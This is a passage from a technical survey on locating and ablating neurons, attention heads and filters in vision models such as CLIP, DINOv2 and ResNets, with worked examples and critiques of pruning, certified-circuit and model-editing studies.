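The sum is correct in both columns, and the early head's term is zero in both. But switching off the early head changes the model's answer, because it leaves the late head with little input. The early head's effect is entirely indirect, so it is included in the late head's term.

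Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measure one kind of indirect effect, the one that runs from a feed-forward neuron through a single later attention layer to the output. If neuron $n$ in layer $l$ has activation $p_i$ at position $i$ and writes along the vector $\mathbf{w}$, this second-order effect is

$$\phi_n = \sum_{l' > l}\, \sum_{h}\, \sum_i \big(p_i\, \alpha_i^{l',h}\big)\big(P\, W^{l',h}\, \mathbf{w}\big).$$

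The last bracketed term is the same for every photograph, so each new photograph requires measuring only the neuron's activations and the heads' attention weights.

Replacing the second-order effects of all the neurons in layer 9 of a ViT-B-32 version of CLIP with their averages left an ImageNet accuracy of 29.6%. These neurons therefore matter a great deal, even though feed-forward steps contribute almost nothing directly to the output. The effects were largest in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct contributions. Much of what is attributed to late heads in the sum is therefore information that neurons computed earlier.

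When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the activations of the layer-9 neurons themselves, accuracy was 52.3%, higher than the earlier 29.6% even though this intervention affects everything downstream. They attribute the smaller loss to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a missing part. The 52.3% measures how well the network performs without what those neurons compute about each photograph, while the 29.6% reflects how much of its usual answer depends on the paths from them through later heads. The second-order effect leaves out a neuron's influence on where later heads attend and on other neurons.

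Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for fewer than 2% of photographs and stayed close to a single direction, which researchers could describe in words. Many neurons had several unrelated meanings, such as one that pushed the output towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet". To test the descriptions, the researchers generated pictures of one class that included objects sharing neurons with another class. When CLIP had to choose between dog and deer, it mistook an average of 22.7 out of 100 such pictures of dogs for deer, compared with 0.3 when the researchers picked the neurons at random. For four other pairs of classes, the average was between 5.3 and 8.0.

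### What a text label leaves open

TextSpan describes how a head's output varies, but the model's decision may not depend on that variation. A colour head's output might differ greatly between red and blue cars, but if "sports car" and "convertible" are equally close to "red" in CLIP's space, that difference doesn't affect the margin between the two classes.

Even when a labelled property matters, the head with that label may not be necessary. At least four heads in layers 21 and 22 of ViT-L have colours among their first descriptions, so removing one would leave the others. A label also doesn't show that a head helps the model. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports that removing a single head from CLIP can raise recall in image retrieval by up to 1.2%.

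Testing whether a head does what its label suggests requires intervening on it. Gandelsman and colleagues did this when they removed location heads to reduce CLIP's reliance on misleading backgrounds. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) intervene on heads that read text in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They object that text-based decomposition ignores where in the image a head gets its information. The sum does contain a term for each position, but TextSpan adds these terms together before it chooses descriptions.

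Liu and colleagues first train a sparse autoencoder-like model that splits each late head's output into features. They then add text to photographs at known positions and calculate, from gradients, how much each patch supports each feature. A head's score compares the average support from patches with text, $T$, to the average from the other patches, $O$:

$$\frac{T}{T + O}.$$

For a single feature, values of 0.03 and 0.01 give a score of 0.75. The researchers average these scores over each head's features and classify heads with unusually high averages for their layer as text-reading heads. In those heads, they make the class token attend only to itself, so it receives nothing from the patches.

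They tried this on five CLIP models and three existing collections of photographs with misleading words in them. Averaged over the models, the share of objects recognised correctly rose from 55.1% to 70.8% on the first collection, 45.6% to 75.8% on the second and 55.1% to 71.6% on the third. On ordinary photographs it fell only from 81.5% to 81.1%. These results show that the selected heads as a group carry much of the misleading text's influence, but finding out whether each head is needed would take a separate test of each one.

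## Ranking attention heads by switching them off

ViT-B/16 has only 144 attention heads, so researchers can test each one separately. How they switch a head off affects what the test measures.

### Ways to switch off a head

As with other components, an experimenter can switch off a head by replacing its output with zero or with its mean, either at every token or only at the class token. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) zeroes only what a head adds to the class token, so later heads can still use what it added to the image patches.

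Another approach changes the head's attention weights. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* introduces the Attention Ablation Technique (AAT), which multiplies the weight of every image patch by 0.1 and then rescales all the weights to sum to one again. If a head gives a share $s$ of its attention to the patches, the new share is

$$s' = \frac{0.1\,s}{1 - 0.9\,s}.$$

| Share on patches before | Share on patches after |
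|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 |

AAT therefore nearly cuts off a head that divides its attention evenly between the class token and the patches, but hardly changes one that attends almost entirely to patches. A head of the second kind could look unimportant in this test even if it is important.

In one experiment, Hufe and colleagues avoided the problem in CLIP heads that pass on written text by fixing the class token's attention to itself at a chosen value $\alpha$ and scaling the patches' weights to sum to $1-\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ made typographic attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. Even at $\alpha = 1$, a head still passes on the class token's own content, which includes what earlier layers gathered from the image.

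### CLIP's heads one at a time

The AAT researchers tested all 144 heads of a Chinese version of CLIP with a ViT-B image encoder. The model received a caption and had to find the matching photograph in COCO-CN, a collection of photographs with Chinese captions. They measured mean recall, which averages the percentages of captions whose photograph came first, in the top five and in the top ten. The intact model scored 79.9 on about 1,000 validation photographs. Switching off single heads had these effects:

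| Change in mean recall | Number of heads |
|---|---|
| falls by more than 0.5 points | 12 |
| changes by 0.5 points or less | 125 |
| rises by more than 0.5 points | 7 |

Nine of the 19 heads with larger effects are in the last layer. These nine include the head that raised mean recall the most when switched off, by 1.2 points to 81.1, and the head that lowered it the most, by 3.7 points to 76.2.

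In the published scores, 63 of the 144 removals raised mean recall, but 49 of those gains were 0.3 points or less. A gain of 0.1 points is about three more successes out of 3,000 (1,000 captions at three cut-offs), which could easily be chance.

The researchers then switched off all the heads whose individual removal had helped. Mean recall rose from 79.9 to 82.5 on the same photographs and from 81.1 to 82.6 on new ones. The second gain is the fairer measure because luck on the first photographs had affected which heads counted as harmful. Both gains are far smaller than the sum of the single-head gains, roughly 15 points. Some of those single-head gains were luck and others probably overlapped, so adding up single-head scores poorly predicts the effect of removing a whole set.

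### Searching for a better set

With 144 heads there are about $2\times10^{43}$ possible sets to remove. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), a study of language models, avoided this search by ranking heads with a gradient-based estimate and removing them in that order. AAT searches for a set directly, in one of two ways. The first is a genetic algorithm:

1. Start with 48 candidate sets, each written as a string of 144 on-off switches.
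2. For 1,000 photographs with captions, measure how much more similar each caption is to its own photograph than to the most similar wrong one. The average is the set's score.
3. Select high-scoring sets, swap stretches of switches between them and flip some switches at random.
4. Repeat for up to 100 generations.

To save time, step 2 compares each caption only with the wrong photographs that the intact model ranked highest and with a random sample that changes every generation.

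The alternative, a gradient search, replaces the fixed factor of 0.1 with a separate factor between 0 and 1 for each head. It trains these factors with CLIP's original training objective and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. On a machine with eight graphics processors, the gradient search took 2 minutes for the English ViT-B, while the genetic search took 30.

This table gives the mean recall of the Chinese models on COCO-CN photographs that neither search had used:

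| Image encoder | Intact | Individually harmful heads off | Genetic search | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 81.1 | 82.6 | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| ViT-L | 82.4 | 83.8 | 84.7 | 85.3 |
| ViT-H | 85.1 | 86.7 | 87.0 | 88.0 |

Both searches beat the simple combination, though for ViT-H the genetic search beat it by only 0.3 points. The English models gained 1.3 to 2.6 points on a similar test. They also gained 1 to 1.5 points of accuracy on ImageNet after the researchers added captions in the style of ImageNet's class phrases to the search data.

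The genetic search switched off between 28% and 40% of the heads, depending on the model, but not all of these heads are necessarily harmful. Removing a head that has no effect leaves the score unchanged, so chance can decide whether it stays on.

A head can also be harmful for one task and useful for another. On the ReCoS retrieval benchmark, the genetic search raised the share of captions matched correctly at the first attempt from 74.8% to 77.4% for natural photographs, but lowered it from 17.1% to 14.6% for pictures of program code, calculations and Chinese text. The search data contained only natural photographs, so the search did not test whether a head helps with the other pictures.

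Hufe and colleagues use a simpler search to protect CLIP from typographic attacks. They rank heads by how much of the class token's attention to the patches falls on written text. They then switch off heads one at a time in that order, leaving each off only if accuracy on attacked photographs improves. The search stops when accuracy on ordinary photographs has fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have brought no improvement. Switching off the final sets, which contained at most 10.1% of the heads, raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs by up to 22 points. However, the search could reject both heads in a pair if either can pass on the misleading word by itself, because switching off one won't help while the other is on.

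AAT and Dyslexify keep the same heads off for every image. Liu and colleagues also describe a version that decides separately for each photograph. They measure how much a head usually adds to the class token on photographs without text. At test time, they suppress the head only if its addition is unusually large. For example, with a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a threshold of two standard deviations above the mean, they would suppress the head if it added 3.5 but not if it added 2.4. They report that this preserves the protection against attacks and barely reduces accuracy on ordinary photographs.

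### Learning which heads to keep

Książek, Suszyński and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, choose heads during training. Their method, SAPER, gives each head a score $r_i$, which starts out random. It converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$, the number of heads to keep:

$$p_i = L\!\left(\frac{r_i - b}{\tau}\right), \qquad L(x) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 e^{x} & x \le 0 \\ 1 - \tfrac12 e^{-x} & x > 0. \end{cases}$$

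The cut-off $b$ takes whatever value makes the weights add up to $k$, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharp the choice is. Suppose four heads have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the aim is to keep two. The cut-off is then 0.5, and these are the weights:

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 | Score −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

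At a high temperature, every head stays partly on, so training can still raise the score of a head that currently scores low. Książek and colleagues lower the temperature as training goes on. They then remove all but the $k$ highest-scoring heads and train the smaller network further. In nearly all experiments, they froze the attention weights and trained the rest of the network. They also cluster heads and map their attention, but SAPER selects heads only by the learned scores.

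They tested SAPER on two sizes of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. Fine-tuning trained the pruned network to predict the correct class, while distillation trained it to reproduce the original model's internal representations. These are the accuracies on ImageNet:

| Heads kept | ViT-S, fine-tuned | ViT-S, distilled | ViT-B, fine-tuned | ViT-B, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
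| all (72 or 144) | 80.7% | – | 84.1% | – |
| 48 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.7% | 82.0% |
| 36 | 77.5% | 78.9% | 77.7% | 81.3% |
| 24 | 74.8% | 78.0% | 74.8% | 80.6% |
| 12 | 68.2% | 71.8% | 64.3% | 77.5% |
| 6 | 60.3% | 68.9% | 58.8% | 73.0% |

Distillation did better than fine-tuning in every case, and its advantage was largest when few heads remained. With fine-tuning, the larger model lost its lead at 24 heads and fell behind the smaller one at 12 and 6. But on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, fine-tuning beat distillation for ViT-S at every size.

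Removing 120 of ViT-B's 144 heads cut its computation by only about 31%, because the feed-forward steps remained. RAPTOR, a rival method that replaces the layers with a few that the network uses repeatedly, scored 0.6 to 1.7 points higher than SAPER on ImageNet with ViT-B at 24 to 48 heads, but needed nearly twice as much computation.

### What accuracy after retraining measures

With six heads left, at least half of ViT-B's 12 layers have no attention at all, yet the distilled model classified 73% of photographs correctly. It doesn't follow that the original DINOv2 relied on only six heads, because the rest of the network had since learned to work without the other 138. Suppose a model is 84% accurate and someone removes either of two sets of heads:

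| Set removed | Accuracy straight after removal | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| P | 75% | 79% |
| Q | 30% | 80% |

The original model depended far more on Q than on P. Q looks slightly less important after retraining, because accuracy at that point measures how well the remaining parts can learn to work without it. Accuracy immediately after removal is a better measure of what the original model depended on, although some of the drop may come from feeding later layers unfamiliar values.

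Retraining also made a large difference in a language model. *Know What You Don't Need* (2020) pruned heads from BERT and found that one pruning method did much better with retraining than without it.

However, accuracy after pruning and retraining reflects the original training as well as the retraining. In translation models, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* removed almost three quarters of the encoder's heads and more than a third of the other heads with no noticeable loss of quality. Models trained from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned models did worse.

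SAPER's scores are even harder to interpret as a description of DINOv2, because the other weights change while the scores are learned. It would help to measure the accuracy of the chosen heads in the original network, before retraining. Measuring the accuracy of an equal number of randomly chosen heads after the same retraining would also show how much the choice of heads matters.

### Heads that back one another up

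Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) show in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* that single-head tests can fail when several heads carry the same information. They studied ten models that combine an image encoder with a language model. The heads they tested move information from the image to the text inside the language model, so the results may not apply to heads in an image encoder. Each model had to name the main object in a photograph in one word, and was tested on 200 photographs for which it had already answered correctly.

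Switching off a head means replacing the keys and values it reads from the image with averages over 100 photographs. The keys help set the attention weights, and the values are the content the head passes on. The head can still read the question, so it loses only its access to the current photograph.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, switching off all 1,024 attention heads removes the image's whole effect on the score of the correct word. The first experiment switched off one head at a time, and in 80% of cases, no single head accounted for more than 5% of that effect.

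They then adapted COAR's regression. For each photograph, they ran the model 10,000 times with a random 75% of the heads switched off, and fitted one score per head. On runs left out of the fit, the scores explained 77% to 92% of the variation on average, depending on the model.

They tested the resulting ranking in two ways. First they switched every head off, then switched heads back on from the top of the ranking until more than 80% of the effect returned. In the second test, they began with every head on and switched heads off in the same order until less than 20% remained. Both tests took fewer heads with the regression ranking than with rankings by single-head ablation or by attention to the image. A head's attention to the image did not clearly correlate with its regression score.

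Removing the effect took many more heads than restoring it, and this gap was wider in larger models. Redundancy would explain both results. If either of two heads can produce the effect, switching one on is enough to restore it, but both must be switched off to remove it.

As with COAR's scores for duplicate filters, the scores of such heads depend on the share of heads that are off. Suppose three heads all supply the same information, and any one of them is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1. Switching off one of them matters only if the other two are already off. If each head is off with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$, which is also the score that the regression gives each of the three:

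| Share of heads off | Score of each of the three heads |
|---|---|
| one head at a time | 0 |
| 12.5% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.56 |
| 87.5% | 0.77 |

A head that raised the output by 1 and had no backup would score 1 in every row. At high shares, the three heads' scores add up to more than 1, which is their combined contribution, so the scores are better for finding these heads than for dividing the output among them.

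Kim and colleagues varied the share of heads switched off from 12.5% to 87.5% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Rankings fitted with more than half of the heads off needed fewer heads in both tests, and results were similar across these shares. The improvement in the test that starts with the intact model is better evidence, because the test that starts with every head off favours scores fitted with most heads off.

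Switching off 75% may be too much for other models. Here the language model keeps working and loses only information about the image. Shah and colleagues, however, found that switching off 15% of a ResNet's filters did considerable damage. The method also takes a lot of computation, about 0.81 hours per photograph on one graphics processor.

Self-repair, described earlier for CLIP's neurons, can also reduce the measured effect of removing a head. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model increased a later attention layer's effect on the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that self-repair only partly compensates for removing a single head. The output still fell, but by less than the head's direct contribution.

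Some of the apparent repair after a head is removed may come from components that already opposed it in the intact model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that some components oppose others in this way. Suppose head A adds 3 to the output and head B always subtracts a third of whatever A adds. Removing A also removes the 1 that B subtracted, so the output falls by only 2, although B hasn't started to do anything new. In this case the single-head test is right about the effect of removing A, and there is no backup head to look for.

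### Choosing a method

Single-head ablation is the best first step in explaining one decision of a vision transformer, because it takes 144 runs and directly measures how much the intact network depends on each head. A large drop in the output shows that the network depends on that head, but a drop near zero can mean either that the head is unimportant or that another head backs it up. Switching off all the low-scoring heads together in one more run helps distinguish these cases. If the output hardly changes, the network can do without them for this image. If it falls sharply, some of them matter in combination, and testing smaller groups can narrow down which ones.

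Fitting scores to many joint ablations is worth the extra computation when that check reveals backups, or when the goal is to predict the effect of removing many different sets of heads. Removing more than half of the heads in each ablation is better for finding backups, provided the model still works with that many removed. For prediction, removing a share close to that of the planned removals should give better results. If the only aim is to improve performance on a task, a direct search such as AAT's is more suitable, followed by a final test on data the search did not use.

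Pruning with retraining is the right choice for building a smaller model. It can also provide evidence about the original model if researchers record accuracy after removing the heads but before retraining.

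## Testing whether the located parts do the work

Every scoring method returns a top-ranked set of filters, neurons or heads, even if the network barely relies on any of them. To check that a set matters as much as its scores suggest, an experimenter can run these tests in order:

1. Remove the chosen parts and see how far accuracy falls.
2. Keep only the chosen parts, replace everything else, and see how much accuracy survives.
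3. Do the same with random sets of the same size from the same layers.
4. Repeat the tests with another replacement value, such as means instead of zeros.
5. Run all of this on images that played no part in choosing the set.

Removing the set of located parts tests whether the intact network depends on it. Keeping only that set tests whether it is enough to produce the decision without the rest of the network.

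Removing random sets shows how much damage any removal of that size would do. The random sets need to come from the same layers as the chosen set because layers differ in both size and importance. The first layer of ResNet-50 has 64 of the network's 22,720 filters, and every later layer depends on them. Ten random filters from the whole network would include a first-layer filter about 3% of the time, so almost any ten first-layer filters would seem unusually important in comparison. The number of random sets also matters. With 99 random sets, a chosen set that is no more important than a random one has a 1 in 100 chance of doing more damage than all of them.

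Repeating the test with a second replacement value helps separate the effect of losing the parts from the effect of feeding later layers unfamiliar numbers. Testing on new images guards against lucky choices of parts, like those that inflated AAT's gains on the photographs used to pick the heads.

These are invented accuracies for a set of 200 neurons, measured on new photographs:

| Test | Chosen set | Random sets, average |
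|---|---|---|
| intact network | 80% | 80% |
| set removed, zeros | 24% | 78% |
| set removed, means | 30% | 79% |
| only the set kept, zeros | 2% | 0% |
| only the set kept, means | 6% | 1% |

The set passes the removal test, because the network fails without it but still works well without random neurons. It fails the retention test, because it can't classify photographs by itself. The 200 neurons might detect edges and textures that hundreds of later neurons turn into a decision. The network needs these neurons, but it would be wrong to say that they make the decision. If accuracy had been 70% with all other neurons set to their means, the 2% accuracy with zeros would mostly be an effect of the zeros, and the set would have passed the retention test.

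Retention tests also need images of other classes, to catch a set that gives every image the same answer.

### A guarantee against small changes in the images

Testing a set on new images doesn't show whether the method would have picked the same set from other images. Vi-CD's circuits, for example, varied with the sample of photographs. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this with a procedure that works with any method that selects components from a set of images:

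1. Make 1,000 copies of the image set, and drop each image from each copy with probability $p$.
2. Run the selection method on every copy and count how often it picks each component.
3. Put a component in the circuit if more than a share $\tau$ of the copies pick it, and rule it out if more than a share $\tau$ don't. Otherwise it is undecided, and the circuit leaves it out.

A statistical test in the last step allows for chance in the counts. The guarantee is that the decisions on all components except the undecided ones stay the same if someone adds, deletes or swaps up to

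$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

images. It holds with 99.9% confidence.

For vision models, Anani and colleagues mostly set $p$ to 0.6 and $\tau$ to 0.95. Suppose someone swaps one image. Each copy has a 60% chance of leaving that image out, and then the swap makes no difference to it. The swap can therefore change the share of copies that pick a component by at most 40 percentage points. A component that started above 95% stays above 55%, which is still a majority. With $r$ swaps, a copy leaves out all the affected images with probability $p^r$, so the majority survives as long as

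$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac12,$$

and solving this for $r$ gives the formula.

With these settings the formula gives 1.17, which rounds down to 1, so the guarantee in the main vision experiments covers a change to one image out of 50. It ensures only that the majority will hold, not that the share will still meet the 95% threshold. After a swap, a component's share could fall from 96% to 60%, and a new run of the procedure would then mark the component as undecided and leave it out.

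A larger $r$ requires dropping more images. To cover 59 changes, $p$ must be 0.99, so each copy keeps an average of half an image out of 50, or ten out of 1,000. Circuits with this guarantee did badly with 50 images per class, but with 1,000 they beat uncertified circuits on all five collections of photographs in the study. The procedure adds little computation because the copies can share the scores of individual images. It took 2.4 seconds for one class, compared with 1.0 second for a single run of the selection method.

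A stable choice of neurons can still be a bad one. If 48 of 50 bee photographs contain greenery, neurons that respond to greenery could be chosen as stably as neurons that respond to stripes. The procedure is better at excluding neurons that respond to cues found in only some of the photographs. In the circuit for digital watches, the neurons it kept responded to watch faces and dials, while many of those it left undecided responded to hands and wrists.

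### How well the certified circuits classify

Anani and colleagues tested retention on ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. The selection method kept the channels with the highest relevance at the outputs of the network's four groups of blocks, and the experimenters set all other channels there to zero. They found circuits for 100 classes on ImageNet photographs and tested them on the same photographs and on four other collections. These are the accuracies at the circuit size that worked best, with the share of channels kept in brackets:

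| Photographs | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A, chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| OOD-CV, unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-C, blurred | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| ImageNet-O, objects outside ImageNet's classes | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |

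The circuits are much more accurate than the network they come from, which is suspicious. Each circuit was tested only on photographs filed under its own class, so a circuit biased towards that class would score well without recognising anything. The last row makes this explanation more likely, because ImageNet-O contains objects that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. The 98% there presumably means that the circuits labelled pictures of other things as their own class. Running the crocodile circuit on photographs of other animals would show how often it wrongly outputs "crocodile".

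The results support the claim that certified circuits keep their class's score high with fewer channels. Averaging over many copies explains only part of the improvement. A simple majority vote over the same 1,000 copies beat the ordinary circuits, but the certified circuits beat the majority vote by a wide margin on all five collections, so leaving out the undecided channels also helps.

How much certification helps depends on the selection method and the network. When the method ranked channels by activation instead of relevance, certification raised ImageNet accuracy only from 80% to 82%. On ViT-B/16, the best accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two points.

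Repeating the certification 40 times with different random copies gave nearly the same circuits, which overlapped by 97% on average. The images were the same each time, so this shows that 1,000 copies are enough to keep sampling noise low. When Anani and colleagues searched for circuits again on the other collections, the certified circuits generally overlapped more with their ImageNet versions than the ordinary ones did. ImageNet-O was an exception, where the overlaps varied widely for both kinds.

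### Edits as a harder test

A set can pass a removal test just because the whole network depends on it. A targeted edit is harder because one behaviour has to change while the rest stays the same. Shah and colleagues define an effective edit as a set of components $C$ whose removal changes the correct-class margin $f$ by at least $\delta$ on average over the target images, and by at most $\epsilon$ on average over the reference images:

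$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\,\big|f(x, C) - f(x)\big| \ge \delta, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{reference}}\,\big|f(x, C) - f(x)\big| \le \epsilon.$$

Repairing a network's errors by damaging parts of it is even harder, because most damage makes a network worse. Neuron Shapley reported an early test of this kind, which repaired a face classifier.

COAR-Edit, the editing method of Shah and colleagues, finds the set without any further training. It first computes COAR scores for every component on a few target images and a few reference images. For component $k$, let $\mu_T$ and $\mu_R$ be its mean scores on the two sets, $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_R^2$ the variances, and $n_T$ and $n_R$ the numbers of images. The method then compares the two sets with the score described earlier for finding class-specific parts, which is the statistic of a two-sample t-test,

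$$t_k = \frac{\mu_T - \mu_R}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2/n_T + \sigma_R^2/n_R}}.$$

A negative COAR score means the component lowers the margin, so removing it should raise the margin. COAR-Edit removes the components with the most negative $t_k$ to raise accuracy on the target images, or those with the highest $t_k$ to lower it, for example to make the network forget a class. The experimenter decides how many components to remove.

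Here are three invented filters, with 20 target images, 50 reference images and a reference variance of 0.04:

| Filter | Mean score, target | Mean score, reference | Variance, target | $t_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −6.0 |
| Q | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.04 | 0 |
| R | −0.50 | 0 | 4 | −1.1 |

COAR-Edit would remove P first. Removing Q would help the target images more, but it would change the reference images just as much. R lowers the margin on average, but its effect varies so much between target images that the average may be due to chance. The drawback is that $t_k$ measures how reliable a difference is, not how large, so a filter with a tiny but consistent effect can rank above one with a large effect.

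### What COAR-Edit repaired

These are the main repairs of convolutional networks. The first three rows concern versions of ResNet-50, and the last a ResNet-18:

| Target | Filters removed | Accuracy on the target | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| one misclassified photograph | 3 | from wrong to right | average margin unchanged |
| worst group in Waterbirds | 210 | 64% to 83% | average accuracy no lower |
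| worst group in CelebA | 26 | 47% to 85% | test accuracy down by 5% |
| images with a planted trigger | 25 | 37% to 84% | at most 1% change without the trigger |

The photograph in the first row shows a ballpoint pen, which the network had labelled "keyboard". The edit most changed the margins of photographs of similar-looking objects, so the three filters affect a kind of image and not just this one. Shah and colleagues also made a separate edit for every misclassified photograph in ImageNet's validation set. Each edit corrected its photograph and lowered overall accuracy by a median of 0.2%.

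These edits are the weakest evidence of the four, because the filters are chosen and tested on the same photograph. With 22,720 filters to choose from, the method has many chances to find a few whose removal happens to correct one mistake. Shah and colleagues also report that the removed filters came mainly from the last few layers, with more than 25% from the last convolutions of the final three blocks. But those three layers contain 27% of all the filters, so random choice would give about the same share.

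The Waterbirds dataset places photographed birds on backgrounds from other photographs. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but it often misclassifies waterbirds on land and landbirds on water because it relies on the background. Each of the four combinations of bird and background is a group, and worst-group accuracy is the network's accuracy on the group where it is lowest. Choosing the 210 filters took only 20 training photographs from each group, and the accuracies were measured on other photographs, which makes them better evidence that the filters matter for a type of mistake.

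The edit worked less cleanly on CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs. Accuracy averaged over the groups rose from 84% to 90%, but accuracy over the whole test set fell by 5%. The two figures can move in opposite directions because the test set contains many more photographs from some groups than others. Under the strict definition of an edit, a drop of this size on the other groups counts against it, though the edit may be worthwhile for someone who cares about the worst group.

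The planted trigger gives the clearest test because the researchers knew what the network had learned. They trained the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a blue square added to half of the aeroplane pictures. Adding the square to test pictures cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. They then used COAR-Edit and ten pairs of pictures, with and without the square, to choose 25 filters, about 1% of the total. Removing these filters restored 47 of the 52 percentage points lost. It also raised the correlation between the network's outputs for the same picture with and without the square from 0.41 to 0.92. The edit therefore reduced the effect of the square itself instead of just making "aeroplane" a less likely answer.

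The main results don't include a comparison with removing random sets of filters. Random removal is unlikely to restore 47 points, but it could plausibly account for part of a smaller improvement. The CLIP experiments below show why this comparison matters.

### Removing background heads from CLIP

Gandelsman and colleagues also used Waterbirds, but chose the parts to remove by what they appeared to represent. They read the text labels of CLIP's late attention heads, marked those about places and settings, and replaced the direct contributions of these heads with averages. As a control, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result. These are the worst-group accuracies, in percent:

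| Heads removed | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| ten random heads, best of five trials | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| location heads | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

On ViT-L-14, removing location heads raised accuracy by 25.2 points, while the best of five random removals raised it by 10 points, so the heads' labels may not explain all of the gain. Using the best of five makes the control stricter, since an average random removal would do worse. But the control may still be lenient if the random heads came from the whole model, because on average fewer than two of the ten would be in the last four layers, which make nearly all the useful direct contributions. Ten random heads from those four layers would be a fairer comparison.

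The labels in the experiment came from ImageNet photographs, so the choice of heads couldn't be tuned to Waterbirds. But people had to decide which labels were about location, so different people might choose different heads.

### Locating and correcting biased heads

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, replace the human judgement with a comparison of CLIP's right and wrong answers. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct, uses photographs in which the background conflicts with the bird. The background probably caused the wrong answers, while heads that recognise the bird probably outweighed it in the right ones.

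The method measures each head's direct contribution to the margin between the two classes and, for each photograph, counts only the head with the largest contribution. It then compares how often each head ranks first among the wrong answers and among the right ones. For example, if a head ranks first in 50% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, the method treats it as a background head. If the figures are 5% and 45%, the method treats it as a class head. The comparison must be limited to photographs in which bird and background conflict. When Yeo and colleagues used all the photographs instead, the method confused the two kinds of head in ViT-B-16, and worst-group accuracy was 15%.

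The correction has two parts. The method replaces the contributions of the background heads with averages. In the class heads, it strengthens directions that separate the classes. GPT-4o lists visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, and CLIP's text encoder turns each difference into a direction $\mathbf{u}$. A head's contribution $\mathbf{z}$ then becomes

$$\mathbf{z} + \frac{\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{u}}{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{u}}\,\mathbf{u},$$

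which doubles the part of $\mathbf{z}$ that lies along $\mathbf{u}$. If $\mathbf{z}$ is (3, 1) and $\mathbf{u}$ is (1, 0), the result is (6, 1).

These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, in percent. The intact models start from different figures than in the previous table (ViT-H-14 from 50.3 instead of 37.2), so the rows are best compared within each table:

| Change | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
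|---|---|---|---|
| none | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| background heads removed | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| class heads strengthened | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| both | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| both, applied to random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |

Average accuracy also rose, from 72.1% to 74.6% on ViT-B-16, 72.3% to 84.1% on ViT-L-14 and 69.5% to 74.9% on ViT-H-14. The method requires labels for the background and bird in each photograph used for selection. When CLIP predicted these labels itself, worst-group accuracy was 61.8%, 75.5% and 73.7%, so only the smallest model did clearly worse than with the original labels.

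The complete method works well as a repair, but only the second row, where the background heads are removed, is evidence that those heads cause the errors, and its gains are smaller. Strengthening the class heads helped more than removing the background heads in all three models, but adding a helpful signal can raise accuracy whatever caused the original mistakes. Still, a gain of 7.3 points in ViT-L-14 is substantial given that the method removed just one of the model's 384 heads.

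The random heads received both changes, so they aren't a matched control for removal alone. Their poor results may come from strengthening bird directions in heads that have little to do with birds. When Yeo and colleagues removed heads chosen by their text labels, worst-group accuracy was 62.3%, 61.8% and 58.7%. For removal alone, the automatic choice was therefore about as good as the manual one on two models and ten points worse on ViT-L-14.

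Yeo and colleagues also tested CLIP on naming the background instead of the bird. Removing the "background" heads they had located reduced performance relatively little, while removing heads that their method selected for recognising backgrounds reduced it much more. They conclude that the located heads link a background with a type of bird, and that other heads recognise the background itself. If so, removing the located heads is a better repair than removing every head labelled as relating to places, because CLIP can still distinguish water from land.

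The evidence is weaker on other photographs. Yeo and colleagues tested the background heads they had found with Waterbirds on CounterAnimal, which includes photographs of animals in unusual surroundings. When they also strengthened the class heads, accuracy on these photographs rose by only 0.2 to 1.1 points.

### Gender bias and the trouble with gaps

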